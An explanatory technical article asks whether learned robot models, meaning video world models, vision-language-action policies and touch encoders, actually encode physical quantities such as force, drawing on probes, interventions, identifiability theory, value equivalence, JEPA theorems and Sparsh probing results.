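# Do learned robot models encode physical quantities such as force, or only what their task needs?

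## What it means for a robot model to encode force

Robot models are neural networks that predict a robot's next sensor readings or choose its next action. Engineers train them on recorded sensor readings, camera images and motor commands, often without any measurement in newtons of force (the push or pull between two bodies). Yet force strongly affects what those recordings contain, such as how far a soft fingertip flattens, whether a cup slips, or whether a stiff drawer opens. Researchers have therefore asked whether a network trained on such data represents force in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, or represents only what its training task requires. The same question arises for mass, friction and stiffness, which no single observation shows directly.

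A robot gripper might have a touch sensor in one fingertip that outputs a set of 44 numbers a hundred times a second. A network receives the last few sets, together with the command to the gripper's motor, and predicts the next set. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, without any labels giving the force in newtons. An engineer then notices that one combination of the network's activations increases whenever the gripper squeezes harder. This combination may represent force, but it may also represent the motor command, the area of skin in contact or the pressure of the fluid inside the fingertip, because all of these increase together during a squeeze.

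### The models and what they train on

The gripper's network is a small world model. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned system whose internal representations capture reusable structure of the environment and so support prediction, imagination or planning. This definition assumes that the structure is reusable, which is part of what is in dispute. In practice, researchers apply the term more loosely to networks that predict how observations, or the network's own encoding of them, will change, often given the robot's actions. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) counts large video generators such as Wan and Cosmos as world models. Training targets vary a good deal even among networks that learn from the same kind of video. VideoMAEv2 predicts masked pixels, while V-JEPA predicts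 features, which are an internal encoding of the missing parts.

A policy maps observations to actions. Engineers usually train it to copy recorded demonstrations or to earn reward by trial and error, so its loss (the error that training reduces) concerns what the robot should do rather than what its sensors will register. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "open the drawer" and outputs robot actions. Examples include OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T. The distinction between policies and world models is becoming less clear, since DreamZero predicts future video and robot actions jointly.

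Nearly all these systems are trained without force data. Tristram and colleagues examined 13 models from these groups, along with some image encoders, and none of them takes force as an input or predicts it directly. Such robot models commonly output motion targets. A low-level controller, the software that drives the motors towards each target, then determines how hard the robot pushes. Exceptions include TA-VLA, a VLA model that takes torque as an input and also predicts it.

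### What a touch sensor registers

Even a network that works from touch may not receive force as an input, because a touch sensor need not output force or pressure. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, so a fingertip that presses with 2 newtons exerts 20 kilopascals on one square centimetre and 80 kilopascals on a quarter of that area. The sensor's reading is a voltage, an impedance or an image that depends on the force, the contact area, the material and the sensor's construction.

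The readings of the BioTac, a fingertip sensor made by SynTouch, relate to force only indirectly. A rubbery skin surrounds a rigid core, and a weakly conductive liquid fills the space between them. Pressing on the skin displaces the liquid and changes the electrical impedance at 19 electrodes on the core. A transducer measures the liquid's pressure as one steady value and 22 rapid samples, and a heated thermistor provides two temperature signals. These are the 44 numbers in the gripper example. The steady value measures the liquid's pressure, which differs from the contact force divided by the contact area.

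In *Robust Learning of Tactile Force Estimation through Robot Interaction*, Sundaralingam, Lambert and colleagues trained a network to estimate the force vector on a BioTac fingertip sensor from its electrode values and the contact point. Existing analytic formulas were noisy at small forces and lost accuracy as the push tilted away from the perpendicular, and earlier learned models tended to fit only the data set they were trained on. The team therefore collected data from three setups. They pressed plastic objects against a BioTac bolted to a force-torque sensor, and they had a robot hand push the fingertip against a ball fixed to that sensor. For very small forces, which the force-torque sensor could not resolve, a robot pushed a 0.65-kilogram box across a table and the team calculated the force from the box's motion and friction. Trained on all three sources, 140,000 samples in total,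 the network had a median error of 0.06 newtons in magnitude and 3.5 degrees in direction. Adding the sensor's other signals, including fluid pressure, did not improve the estimate, although the team used the pressure to decide whether the finger was touching anything.

Camera-based touch sensors measure shape instead. In a GelSight sensor, a slab of clear gel is covered with a thin reflective skin. An object pressed into the gel moulds the skin to the shape of its surface. Lights of different colours shine on the skin from different sides, and a camera behind the gel photographs it. Software computes the slope at each pixel from the shading and adds the slopes up into a height map. Black dots under the skin show sideways stretching, and the distance they move is roughly proportional to the force or torque. Yuan, Dong and Adelson (2017) state in *GelSight* that the device basically measures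 geometry and that force is inferred from it. The gel's displacement varies nonlinearly with force, so they too trained a neural network on measured examples.

A touch image depends on more than force. *ControlTac* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims to generate realistic touch images for any requested force, but its generator also needs a real reference image, which supplies the object's geometry and texture and the elasticity of the gel, and a mask that sets the contact location. Individual sensors also differ. In *Zero-Shot Transfer of Force Map Estimation Across GelSight Mini Sensors*, Castaño-Amoros and Gil (2026) say that most touch sensors are still made by hand in research laboratories. Their method redraws each sensor's image in a common style before estimating force, but the mean absolute error was still about 1.1 newtons, with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

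Force measurements are hard to collect, but a robot produces raw readings whenever it touches something. *Sparsh* (Higuera, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for training touch encoders without labels, on more than 460,000 images. The network learns by filling in or matching parts of the images. Researchers across robotics favour prediction as a training task for much the same reason, and it leaves them with capable networks whose internal quantities nobody specified.

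### Three claims in one phrase

"The model encodes force" can mean that force can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model's output depends on an internal force signal, or that the model represents force as a single variable that it reuses in new situations. Each claim needs a different kind of test.

The usual test of decodability is a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from the activations of a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change. A linear probe computes *w·h + b*, where *h* is the vector of activations. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on examples with measured force, then scores the probe on held-out examples. A good score shows that a simple readout can recover information about force from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. A suitable network can also estimate force well from the BioTac's raw electrode values, yet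 we would not say that the electrodes have a concept of force. Similarly, a model's activations may contain information about force only because the model passes its input forward.

Force can also be decodable to different degrees. Tristram and colleagues distinguish between detecting when contact force is applied, tracking how it changes and recovering how large it is. For example, if the true force is 5, 10 and then 5 newtons, a readout of 1, 2 and 1 newtons tracks the relative change exactly but gets every value wrong.

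Testing whether a network's output depends on a component of its activations requires an intervention, a deliberate change to those activations. The researcher adds a chosen direction to them (steering) or removes a component (ablation) and observes the output. If the gripper's network uses the combination of activations that the engineer found, increasing it should shift the predicted reading towards that of a tighter squeeze. If the prediction does not change, the network does not use that combination under the conditions tried, even if it can be decoded accurately with a probe. An intervention can show that the output depends on what the researcher altered, but not whether that was force or, say, contact area, since an increase in either would shift the predicted reading in a similar direction.

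The claim that a model has a reusable force variable is much stronger, because the same internal quantity would have to work for hard and soft objects, for broad and narrow contacts, and for every prediction in which force matters. Researchers can look for evidence of this with a transfer test, in which they fit a readout, or train the whole model, under one set of conditions and score it under another, for instance on steel blocks and then on sponges. Success shows only that the readout or prediction still works after that particular change. If the test fails, the original result depended on something specific to the old conditions, though the problem can lie in either the probe or the network.

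A network's output could depend heavily on force through many scattered, nonlinear features that a linear probe would miss, so a poor probe score does not rule out that the network uses force.

### Physics, or whatever lowers the loss

Many researchers hope that a network will learn physics by learning to predict accurately, without anyone supplying it. This is reasonable because force is a common cause: a harder squeeze displaces the liquid, spreads the contact patch and stretches the gel all at once. A network that has to predict these effects for many objects could compute one underlying quantity and derive the effects from it, rather than model each one separately. Images may also hold useful cues, since people judge an object's weight by its look and scale their first lift to match. Tristram and colleagues consider whether video-based robot models might come to understand physics simply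 by being made larger and trained on more video and robot recordings.

However, training only lowers a loss. There is no particular reason for a network to encode a quantity that does not help lower it, and a quantity that helps a little may be encoded in a distorted form. Tristram and colleagues give the example of a refrigerator and a cabinet whose doors swing along similar paths but need different pulls, because of friction or resistance that a camera can hardly register. A network can predict the video of either door from the path alone. Higuera and colleagues make the related point that a touch encoder optimised to recognise textures may not suit a task that depends on force or slip.

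Some of the disagreement concerns the form of the representation more than its presence. Joseph and colleagues contrast compact physical variables, which a network would compute once and reuse as a physics engine does, with distributed and task-specific ones that still support correct predictions. They trace the contrast to cognitive science, where one camp explains human physical judgement by an internal physics engine and another by rules of thumb particular to each domain, and where several reviewers see a continuum between the two. The contrast yields predictions. If a video model holds the direction of motion as a shared variable, then the activations that carry direction should overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events. (In the video encoders they studied, the two hardly overlapped.)

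Whether a model encodes force probably depends a good deal on the breadth of its training task. A predictor trained on only one cup can rely on a rule specific to that cup, but a shared quantity such as force is more useful for predicting readings across thousands of objects at many speeds, provided the readings determine that quantity.

Neuroscientists have argued over nearly the same question since the 1960s. In 1968 Edward Evarts showed that the firing of pyramidal tract neurons, which run from the cortex towards the spinal cord, is closely related to muscle force. Others then found that motor cortex cells also follow other aspects of movement. Fetz and Cheney (1987) recount that researchers soon recognised covariation with force, or any other movement parameter, as inconclusive evidence of what a cell encodes. In *Saving the baby*, a 1992 reply to critics of his own article on the subject,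 Fetz doubted that the motor system explicitly codes such parameters at all. He observed that the more situations an experimenter adds, the fewer neurons keep tracking the same parameter, which amounts to a failed transfer test. He still acknowledged that some cells track force well, and that the steady firing of certain cells follows static force more linearly than the firing of the individual motor units that produce it. Kalaska (2019), in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of the field, reports that decades of single-neuron work brought no consensus on which parameters any motor area encodes, partly because the laws of motion and the mechanics of the limb couple the parameters to one another. Many researchers have since turned to the joint activity of whole populations of neurons, but Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population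 dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, still call the evidence for a literal representation of parameters inconclusive. Robot models have the same coupling problem, but experimenters can trace the connections in an artificial network instead of only guessing at a neuron's function, as they must with a living one, an advantage Fetz already saw in the small simulated networks of his day.

### Why the answer matters

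Tristram and colleagues list misjudged force as a known failure mode of robot foundation models, the large pretrained models meant for many tasks. They cite FACT, a study that traces VLA failures in contact-heavy work to imprecise actions and missing responses to contact force. How an engineer would repair such a failure depends on which meaning of "encode" applies. If the model's activations hold no information about force, retraining only the layers that output actions cannot supply it, and the robot probably needs a force sensor or a training target that includes force. If the activations hold that information but the actions don't depend on it, a new sensor may change little, and the fault more likely lies in the later layers or in demonstrations where gripping too hard never spoiled the result.

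A robot that shares its workspace with people needs a limit on the force of any contact. An engineer can enforce this limit with a force sensor and a controller that stops the arm. Relying on the learned model instead means assuming that its actions depend on force, and that they depend on it in the same way when the robot touches a person's hand or shoulder, even though its training data may include no such contacts.

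Monitoring that reads a model's internal state needs the same kind of transfer. Suppose a monitor applies a probe to the activations while the robot works and raises an alarm when the decoded force passes a threshold. If the engineer calibrated the probe on flat, rigid parts and it actually tracks contact area, the monitor will raise a false alarm when a light touch on a soft object spreads the contact patch. It will also miss a rising force against a hard, narrow edge, because the patch stays small.

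## What a prediction task requires a model to represent

Representing force helps a network trained on prediction only as far as force improves the predictions it can already make from its other features. For squared error, a common loss for numerical predictions, this improvement has an exact formula.

### The best prediction under squared error

Suppose that a network has to predict a number *y*, such as how far an object will have moved in one second's time. It makes the prediction from its latent state *h*, the vector of activations in which it summarises what it has observed. The same *h* can precede many values of *y*, partly through noise and partly because *h* omits things that matter. The average of those values is the conditional mean, *m(h)*. For any prediction *f(h)*, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

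mean of (*y* − *f(h)*)² = mean of (*y* − *m(h)*)² + mean of (*m(h)* − *f(h)*)²

The first part is the scatter of the outcomes around their average, and it does not depend on *f*. The second part is zero when *f(h)* equals the conditional mean *m(h)*, so *m(h)* is the best possible prediction.

Suppose the network could add a physical parameter *θ*, such as stiffness, to its latent state. Its best prediction becomes *m(h, θ)*, the mean of *y* given both *h* and *θ*, and its squared error falls by the mean of (*m(h, θ)* − *m(h)*)². If *θ* never changes the conditional mean, the error does not fall. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to explain why stiffness became readable in its simulated pushing models only with certain prediction targets.

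Whether a network needs to represent stiffness can depend on what it predicts. In an invented example, a robot finger pokes objects that look identical, half of them soft and half hard. The hard ones move 1 mm further than average and the soft ones 1 mm less, but displacement has a total variance of 400 mm², mostly because some pokes are stronger than others. Peak contact force is 4 N above average for the hard objects and 4 N below it for the soft ones, with a total variance of 25 N². Ignoring stiffness adds 1 mm² to a network's mean squared error on displacement, or 0.25% of the variance, and 16 N² to its error on peak force, or 64%. A network can therefore predict displacement very well without representing stiffness, but it can't do the same for peak force.

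The 0.25% understates how much representing stiffness would help late in training. Once the network's squared error in predicting displacement has fallen to 4 mm², the 1 mm² due to stiffness is a quarter of what remains. A larger network with more data might therefore learn to represent a parameter that a smaller one does not. The time between observation and target matters too, since an error of 0.1 m/s in an object's velocity shifts its predicted position by 1 mm after 10 milliseconds and by 100 mm after a second.

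Some parameters change the spread of outcomes without changing their average. For example, a patchy surface might make sliding distances vary more around the same average. Squared error doesn't reward the network for representing this patchiness, but a loss that scores a whole predicted probability distribution would.

### Quantities that the observations cannot separate

A parameter can also be missing because it is not identifiable, meaning that the observations do not determine it. A force of 2 N on a 1 kg block and a force of 6 N on a 3 kg block both produce an acceleration of 2 m/s², so films of the two pushes could look alike. A network given only the film can estimate the ratio of force to mass, and that ratio is enough to predict the next frames.

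More information can separate force from mass. If the network also receives the motor command, and that command determines the force, then the mass can be inferred from the acceleration. Collisions also help, because heavy and light blocks rebound differently. Even so, doubling every mass and every force in a scene leaves the motion unchanged, so at best only the relative sizes of forces can be inferred from a film. A probe fitted to measured forces can supply the missing scale, provided the scale stays the same from scene to scene.

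The information available about mass also depends on the kind of motion recorded. In the simulator of Tan and colleagues, a gliding object slows at a rate that depends on its drag coefficient and not on its mass, so a recording of a glide contains no information about mass. If a probe for mass fails on such recordings, the failure is due to the data, not the network. Researchers can check whether the information is present by training a separate model to predict mass from the same raw observations, with the true masses as labels.

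Engineers sometimes accept the ambiguity deliberately. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a walking controller for a four-legged robot. Its policy receives eight numbers compressed from 17 properties of the simulated robot and ground, including friction and payload. They note that some properties could vary together and have the same effect on what the robot observes, and that compressing them avoids part of this problem. In their view, the compressed vector does not have to be correct in a "ground truth" sense as long as it leads to the right action.

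### Recoding the latent state

Even when the observations determine force and representing it lowers the loss, the loss does not determine the form in which the network stores force. Let *T* be any invertible transformation of the latent state *h*. A network that stores *T(h)* instead of *h*, and whose later layers undo *T* before computing the prediction, gives the same output for every input and therefore has the same loss.

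A latent state can hold the contact force *F* and the contact area *A* as separate numbers, or it can hold *F + A* and *F − A*, in suitable units. A linear probe can still recover force from the second pair, as half the sum of the two numbers, although no single activation corresponds to it. The network could also hold the pressure *F/A* and the area. Force is then their product, which no linear probe can compute exactly over a wide range of contacts. A researcher using linear probes would conclude that this network encodes pressure well and force less well, even though it has lost no information about either.

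In practice, a network's later layers can do only limited computation, so training may favour representations that those layers can use easily. If the output layer is linear and the network predicts peak contact force, its last layer of activations must contain a direction that follows the predicted peak. That direction exists because the engineer made force a target. There is no similar guarantee that a network predicting pixels or electrode voltages will have a direction for force.

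### A slip predictor and a crush predictor

A network has more freedom in what it represents when the task needs only part of the physics. Suppose a network has to predict whether an object will slip from a fingertip. Under the simplest friction law, the object slips when the sideways load exceeds the friction coefficient times the grip force. The slip ratio is the load divided by that limit, so the prediction depends only on whether this ratio exceeds 1. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a grip of 10 N and a load of 4 N give a slip ratio of 4/(0.5 × 10) = 0.8. A grip of 5 N and a load of 2 N also give 0.8. The network can therefore map both holds to the same activations, and a probe could not then tell the 5 N grip from the 10 N grip.

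Now the engineer adds the question of whether the object will be crushed, which happens above 8 N. The network has to keep the two holds apart, but it still has no need for the exact grip force:

| Grip force | Sideways load | Slip ratio | Crushed (above 8 N)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 2 N | 0.8 | No |
| 10 N | 4 N | 0.8 | Yes |
| 12 N | 4.8 N | 0.8 | Yes |

The holds at 10 N and 12 N have the same answers to both questions, so the network may merge them. It needs only a ratio and a yes-or-no feature, which both depend on grip force but are not grip force itself. Researchers often find this kind of mixture in trained networks.

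Researchers using a probe can easily mistake this mixture for force. They usually score probes by R², the share of a quantity's variance that the readout explains, where 1 is perfect. Suppose grip forces in the test data are spread evenly between 2 and 14 N, and the probe can use only the crush feature. Its best prediction is 5 N when the feature is off and 11 N when it is on. These predictions leave 3 N² of the original 12 N² variance unexplained, so R² is 0.75. That score looks good even though the network holds only one bit of information about grip force. Testing the same probe only on grips above 8 N would reveal this, because the readout would be constant there and its R² could not exceed zero.

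Real objects break at different forces, so suppose the chance of crushing one rises gradually between 7 and 9 N. The conditional mean then changes with force inside that range and hardly at all outside it. The network needs to distinguish forces finely only within the range, so its internal scale for force would be stretched there and compressed elsewhere.

Another prediction task can give the network enough information to determine the grip force without creating a separate force variable. If the network must also predict the sideways load, for instance because the load will swing the arm, it represents both the load and the slip ratio. With the friction coefficient fixed at 0.5, these determine the grip force, so a load of 4 and a slip ratio of 0.8 give a force of 4/(0.5 × 0.8) = 10. However, recovering the force requires dividing the load by the slip ratio, which a linear probe can only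 approximate.

### Models that only have to support planning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, has a formal version of this argument. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) ask what a model of the environment must get right if an agent uses it only for planning. The planning methods they study repeatedly apply a Bellman update, which estimates how good a state is as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible actions and outcomes. The update depends on a policy and on a value function, which assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

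In the slip predictor example, suppose a planning model predicts a grip of 5 N and a load of 2 N when the true outcome is 10 N and 4 N. The slip ratio is the same in both cases. If every value function in the set depends only on that ratio, and the model predicts rewards correctly, its Bellman updates are correct. Its predicted forces are half the true values, but this does not harm planning. If the set also includes a value function that penalises crushing, the updates differ and the model is no longer value equivalent. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), restates that value-equivalent models can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task.

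But Grimm and colleagues also prove that the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink as the sets of policies and value functions grow. With all policies and all value functions, only the true model is left (or no model, if the class under consideration does not contain the true one). For a finite environment with known rewards, *S* states and *A* actions, they show that *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions leave the transition probabilities at most *S*(*SA* − *mk*) free dimensions. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities start with 39,600 free dimensions. Four policies and 50 value functions leave at most 20,000, and four policies with 100 value functions leave none.

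Two features of the theorem limit what it implies about force. It takes the states as given, whereas a robot model has to build its own from sensor readings. It also concerns what a model predicts, not how the model computes its predictions. A lookup table of the correct outcome probabilities for every state and action would be a perfect model in this sense, but it would contain no variable for force.

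### When prediction recovers the hidden state

Two theoretical papers from 2026 give conditions under which prediction recovers a system's hidden variables. Both study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family that includes V-JEPA. These models predict their own encoding of an observation, so recoding the latent state also changes the prediction target. A distorted target may be harder to predict, which removes some of the model's freedom to recode the state.

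Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a version called LeJEPA. Its loss rewards the encoder for giving similar encodings to related observations, such as two nearby video frames. An encoder could achieve this by giving every observation the same encoding, so LeJEPA also pushes the encodings towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. The paper's theorem assumes that the hidden variables also follow this distribution and that each one changes independently, keeping a fraction *ρ* of its value at each step and receiving fresh Gaussian noise. Under these assumptions, an encoder that minimises the loss outputs the hidden variables, altered at most by a rotation or reflection.

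The proof compares how strongly different functions of the hidden variables correlate from one observation to the next. The correlation is *ρ* for a variable itself, *ρ*² for its quadratic component and *ρ*³ for its cubic component, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 when *ρ* = 0.9. If an encoder devotes half the variance of an output to a quadratic distortion, the output's correlation is 0.855 instead of the possible 0.9, and the loss penalises the difference. The Gaussian constraint alone would not be enough to prevent distortion. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a spiral twist that scrambles the variables but leaves the shape of the cloud of points unchanged.

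This result supports using linear probes, since a rotation keeps every hidden variable linearly readable. But it does not guarantee that any single output corresponds to force. If the hidden variables were force and temperature, each output could be an equal mixture of the two.

Klindt and colleagues prove that, among systems whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee that every best encoder is linear. The guarantee weakens gradually when an encoder only comes close to the minimum. In simulations that met the assumptions, linear recovery stayed above an R² of 0.999 for up to 2,048 hidden variables. They also trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint arm. R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles were drawn from the Gaussian process. When the angles came from an agent's movements, the true angles never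 linearly explained more than half the variance of the learned encoding, although a readout of a single angle scored as high as 0.87. Those movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues extend the analysis to models that receive the robot's actions in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026). They assume that the next hidden state is a linear function of the current state *z* and the action *a*, plus Gaussian noise (*Az* + *Ba* + noise), and that each observation contains the whole state, possibly in a nonlinear form. The predictor then recovers the state and its average response to actions, up to a common rotation or reflection, if two further conditions hold.

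One condition limits how much the hidden variables can differ in predictability. For each direction in the hidden state, the current state and action predict some share of the variance in its next value, and the smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. Shares of 0.9 and 0.85 meet the condition, because 0.9 squared is 0.81, but shares of 0.9 and 0.5 do not. In the second case, a quadratic function of the first variable could be more predictable than the second variable, and the loss might favour that function over the variable. A brief impact force is probably much harder to predict than an object's position, so this condition probably doesn't guarantee that a model will recover the force. The condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary, because in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, recovery worsened gradually, without collapsing, as the smallest share fell below the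 square of the largest.

The other condition requires the actions to vary even when the state stays the same. Suppose that the gripper's controller always sets the grip force to exactly 2.5 times the sideways load, and that the skin flattens by 1 unit per newton of load and 2 units per newton of grip. Each newton of load then comes with 6 units of flattening. A model that attributes all 6 units to the load predicts the recorded data perfectly, but it would also predict that gripping harder at the same load has no effect on flattening. A little random variation in the grip removes the ambiguity in principle, but the correction may be weak. Zhang and colleagues show that if the variation has standard deviation *σ*, a model with a small error on the recorded actions can have an error 1/*σ*² times as large on actions that vary with unit standard deviation, which is 100 times as large for *σ*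 = 0.1. Low prediction error on a robot's own demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the effect of force correctly.

The theorems in both papers establish that prediction can be enough in some systems, but force in robot manipulation fits their assumptions poorly. The contact force on a fingertip is zero until the finger touches something and then jumps, so its distribution is far from Gaussian and its dynamics are far from linear. Force and contact area rise together, so they are not independent. Both theorems also assume that the encoder can recover the full state from one observation, which rules out hidden parameters such as mass and friction. Zhang and colleagues leave partially observed and nonlinear dynamics to future work.

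### A representation that can exist

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single representation of the current state can exist from which a linear readout gives the future value of each of several physical quantities, to any desired accuracy. These future values depend on what the robot does next, and the weights of the readout depend on the planned actions.

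Suppose a robot pushes a cart along a track with a varying force for a time *H*. The cart has mass *M* and starts at position *x* with velocity *v*. Its final position is *x* + *vH* + (1/*M*)*I*, where *I* is the force integrated twice over time. The representation (*x*, *v*, 1/*M*) with readout weights (1, *H*, *I*) therefore predicts the final position exactly. This representation encodes mass as 1/*M*, so a linear probe for *M* would be inaccurate over a wide range of masses even though the prediction is perfect.

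The general construction resembles a Taylor series. It stores the current value of a quantity, its rate of change under each motor input, the rates of change of those rates, and so on up to some order. The readout weights are integrals of the planned actions. For several quantities, Jeong and colleagues stack one block per quantity. With seven motor inputs, a second-order expansion takes 73 numbers per quantity, so three quantities need 219. The representation is shared only in that the blocks sit in one vector, and the proof does not require a common force variable for all three quantities.

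The theorem also requires bounded actions, a short enough horizon and dynamics that are real analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. A contact force that stays at zero while the finger approaches and becomes positive on touch is not real analytic, because a real analytic function that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere. The proof therefore does not cover the moment of contact, which matters most for force.

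The theorem shows that a single vector can support linear readouts of several action-dependent quantities at once, but it does not cover training. Jeong and colleagues state that they do not assume a trained model's representation matches their construction, and they examine a trained VLA model separately, with probes and steering.

### Whether many tasks lead back to physics

Someone who expects networks to learn physics can accept all of this and still argue that a ratio and a threshold are enough only because the network predicts two things about one object. With a broad enough range of tasks, physical variables may be the most compact summary that works for every prediction.

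In the crush example, one threshold at 8 N gave a force readout with an R² of 0.75. Suppose the robot instead handles nine kinds of object, with breaking points spaced evenly between 2 and 14 N, and the network has a feature for each. Together, the nine features divide the force range into ten equal intervals and allow an R² of 0.99. At that point, computing grip force once and comparing it with nine thresholds is probably simpler than computing nine separate features from the raw readings. The theorem of Grimm and colleagues lends this argument formal support, since each additional independent use of a model removes some of the ways it can be wrong.

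The tasks have to depend on the variables in different ways, though. If a thousand questions about slip all depend only on the slip ratio, a model can answer them without distinguishing a grip of 5 N from one of 10 N. The training data must also vary enough to separate the variables. If force and contact area always rise together, a model can use either one in place of the other, just as it could use load in place of grip when the controller kept the two in proportion. Finally, the observations must contain enough information to determine the variables, and camera images alone often don't.

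The argument also requires training to favour a shared variable over separate features, either because the network's capacity is limited or because training tends towards simple solutions. This condition is harder to check. A very large network may have room for a separate rule for every kind of object, much as the construction of Jeong and colleagues has a separate block for every quantity. Tightly limiting capacity does not guarantee a shared variable for force either. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer outputs than the eight hidden variables of their simulated system, it kept some combinations of the variables intact and largely lost the rest. A network under such a limit might drop force altogether if force contributed little to its predictions.

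If all these conditions hold, the network would contain enough information to recover force, but it could still store that information as pressure and area, or as a load and a slip ratio. To conclude that it has a reusable force variable, we must also assume that force itself is the most convenient form for later layers to use. This version of the argument can be tested, because it implies that at a fixed network size, a linear force readout fitted on some objects should work better on new ones as the training tasks become more varied.

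## Reading force from models of touch

Researchers can test most directly whether a model encodes force by using a touch sensor, because they can press the sensor with a known force and record the model's activations at the same moment. The usual test is a probe, which is simple to run but can score well for many reasons other than an internal representation of force.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

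Suppose that an engineer wants to probe the touch encoder of a robot fingertip. She freezes the encoder's weights and mounts the fingertip opposite a calibrated force sensor. A robot arm presses the two together thousands of times. For each example *i*, she stores the encoder's activations *hᵢ* and the measured force *Fᵢ*. She then finds the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise

mean of (*Fᵢ* − *w·hᵢ* − *b*)² + *λ*|*w*|²

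where the mean runs over the training examples. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting noise when the encoder has many activations and the examples are few. She chooses *λ* by trying several values on a separate validation set. To read force in three directions, she fits three such readouts.

She scores the probe on presses she did not use to fit it. Many touch studies report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), in newtons, instead of R². How good a given RMSE is depends on the range of forces tested. An RMSE of 0.04 N corresponds to an R² of 0.999 if the test forces are spread evenly between 0 and 5 N, but only 0.52 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 N.

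The choice of test examples matters at least as much. A touch camera that runs at 60 frames a second records almost the same image several times during one press. If the engineer splits the frames at random, the test set will contain near-copies of the training frames, and the score will be too high. Holding out whole presses prevents this. Holding out a whole object or sensor makes the test harder still, because it also measures transfer to an object or sensor that is absent from the training data.

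### Other explanations for a good score

The probe itself may be computing the force. A linear readout from 768 activations to three force components has 2,307 parameters. Many touch studies instead use an attentive probe, a small network that learns how much weight to give each part of the sensor, pools the features and passes the result through further layers. At the same width, its attention layer alone has roughly two million parameters. Such a probe is good at detecting whether information about force is present, but it could calculate force from features that describe only how the gel deforms at each point. It is therefore a poor test of whether the encoder has already calculated force.

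Researchers can measure this problem with a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for language models in 2019. For touch, the engineer would assign an arbitrary number to each of 200 positions on the fingertip, train the same kind of probe to output the number for the position pressed, and test it on new presses at the same positions. Since the numbers have no physical meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it reaches an R² of 0.90 on the arbitrary numbers and 0.95 on force, the force score is weak evidence about how the encoder organises force.

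The encoder may also have passed its input forward without learning anything about force. A network with random weights often preserves much of its input, so the engineer should fit the same probe to a frozen, untrained copy of the encoder. If the untrained copy scores 0.90 and the trained one 0.92, training has made force only slightly easier to read.

A low probe score also needs a comparison, so researchers use a recovery reference, a model trained with force labels on the same raw readings. If the reference scores 0.62 and the probe 0.60, the sensor probably limits both. But if the reference overfits or trains badly, the readings contain more information about force than it recovers.

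Even with all these controls, the probe may be tracking a sensor reading that usually accompanies force. To find out, the engineer has to test conditions in which reading and force come apart:

- **Saturation.** If a sensor's output stops rising at 10 N, presses of 12 N and 15 N give the same reading, and no probe can distinguish them from that reading.
- **Contact area.** When a smooth sphere presses lightly into an elastic gel, the contact area grows as the two-thirds power of the force, so eight times the force gives four times the area. Under a flat-ended indenter the area hardly changes after first contact. A readout that relies on area could therefore work on spheres and fail on flat surfaces.
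- **A new sensor.** Another copy of the same sensor may have a stiffer gel or brighter lights, so the same force produces a different reading.

### Force from touch images

Higuera and colleagues tested Sparsh, their family of touch encoders trained without force labels, using a frozen encoder and an attentive probe. Most Sparsh encoders receive two touch images recorded about 80 milliseconds apart. For the sensors in the force test, software first subtracts an image of the untouched sensor, which makes sideways stretching of the gel easier to see.

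The team trained versions of Sparsh with five objectives. The MAE version reconstructs hidden pixels. DINO and DINOv2 train the encoder to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives a different part of the image. The I-JEPA and V-JEPA versions predict features of hidden regions.

For the force test, a robot arm pressed each sensor against a fixed indenter, then slid the sensor to create sideways force. The team collected 75,000 labelled samples from each of two camera-based sensors, a DIGIT and a GelSight Mini. For each sensor, they fitted the probes on 50,000 samples from a hemispherical and a sharp indenter, then tested them on 25,000 samples from a flat one. Pretraining had included neither these indenters nor these individual sensors. For comparison, the team trained the same encoder and probe end to end from random weights, using only the labelled samples.

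The table gives the RMSE on the flat indenter in millinewtons (thousandths of a newton), averaged over the three directions of force.

| Model | DIGIT, 50,000 labels | DIGIT, 500 labels | GelSight Mini, all labels | GelSight Mini, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 39.3 | 187.5 | 57.2 | 82.4 |
| Sparsh (MAE) | 36.6 | 115.4 | 22.7 | 79.0 |
| Sparsh (DINO) | 36.1 | 98.0 | 20.3 | 53.4 |
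| Sparsh (DINOv2) | 29.3 | 185.9 | 37.3 | 106.0 |
| Sparsh (I-JEPA) | 40.3 | 130.4 | 27.9 | 91.8 |
| Sparsh (V-JEPA) | 39.4 | 130.8 | 33.3 | 80.4 |

On DIGIT, pretraining mainly reduces the number of labels needed. With 50,000 labels, most of the frozen encoders do about as well as the network trained end to end, and only DINOv2 is clearly better. With 500 labels, DINO's error is about half that of the end-to-end network, but DINOv2 no longer has an advantage.

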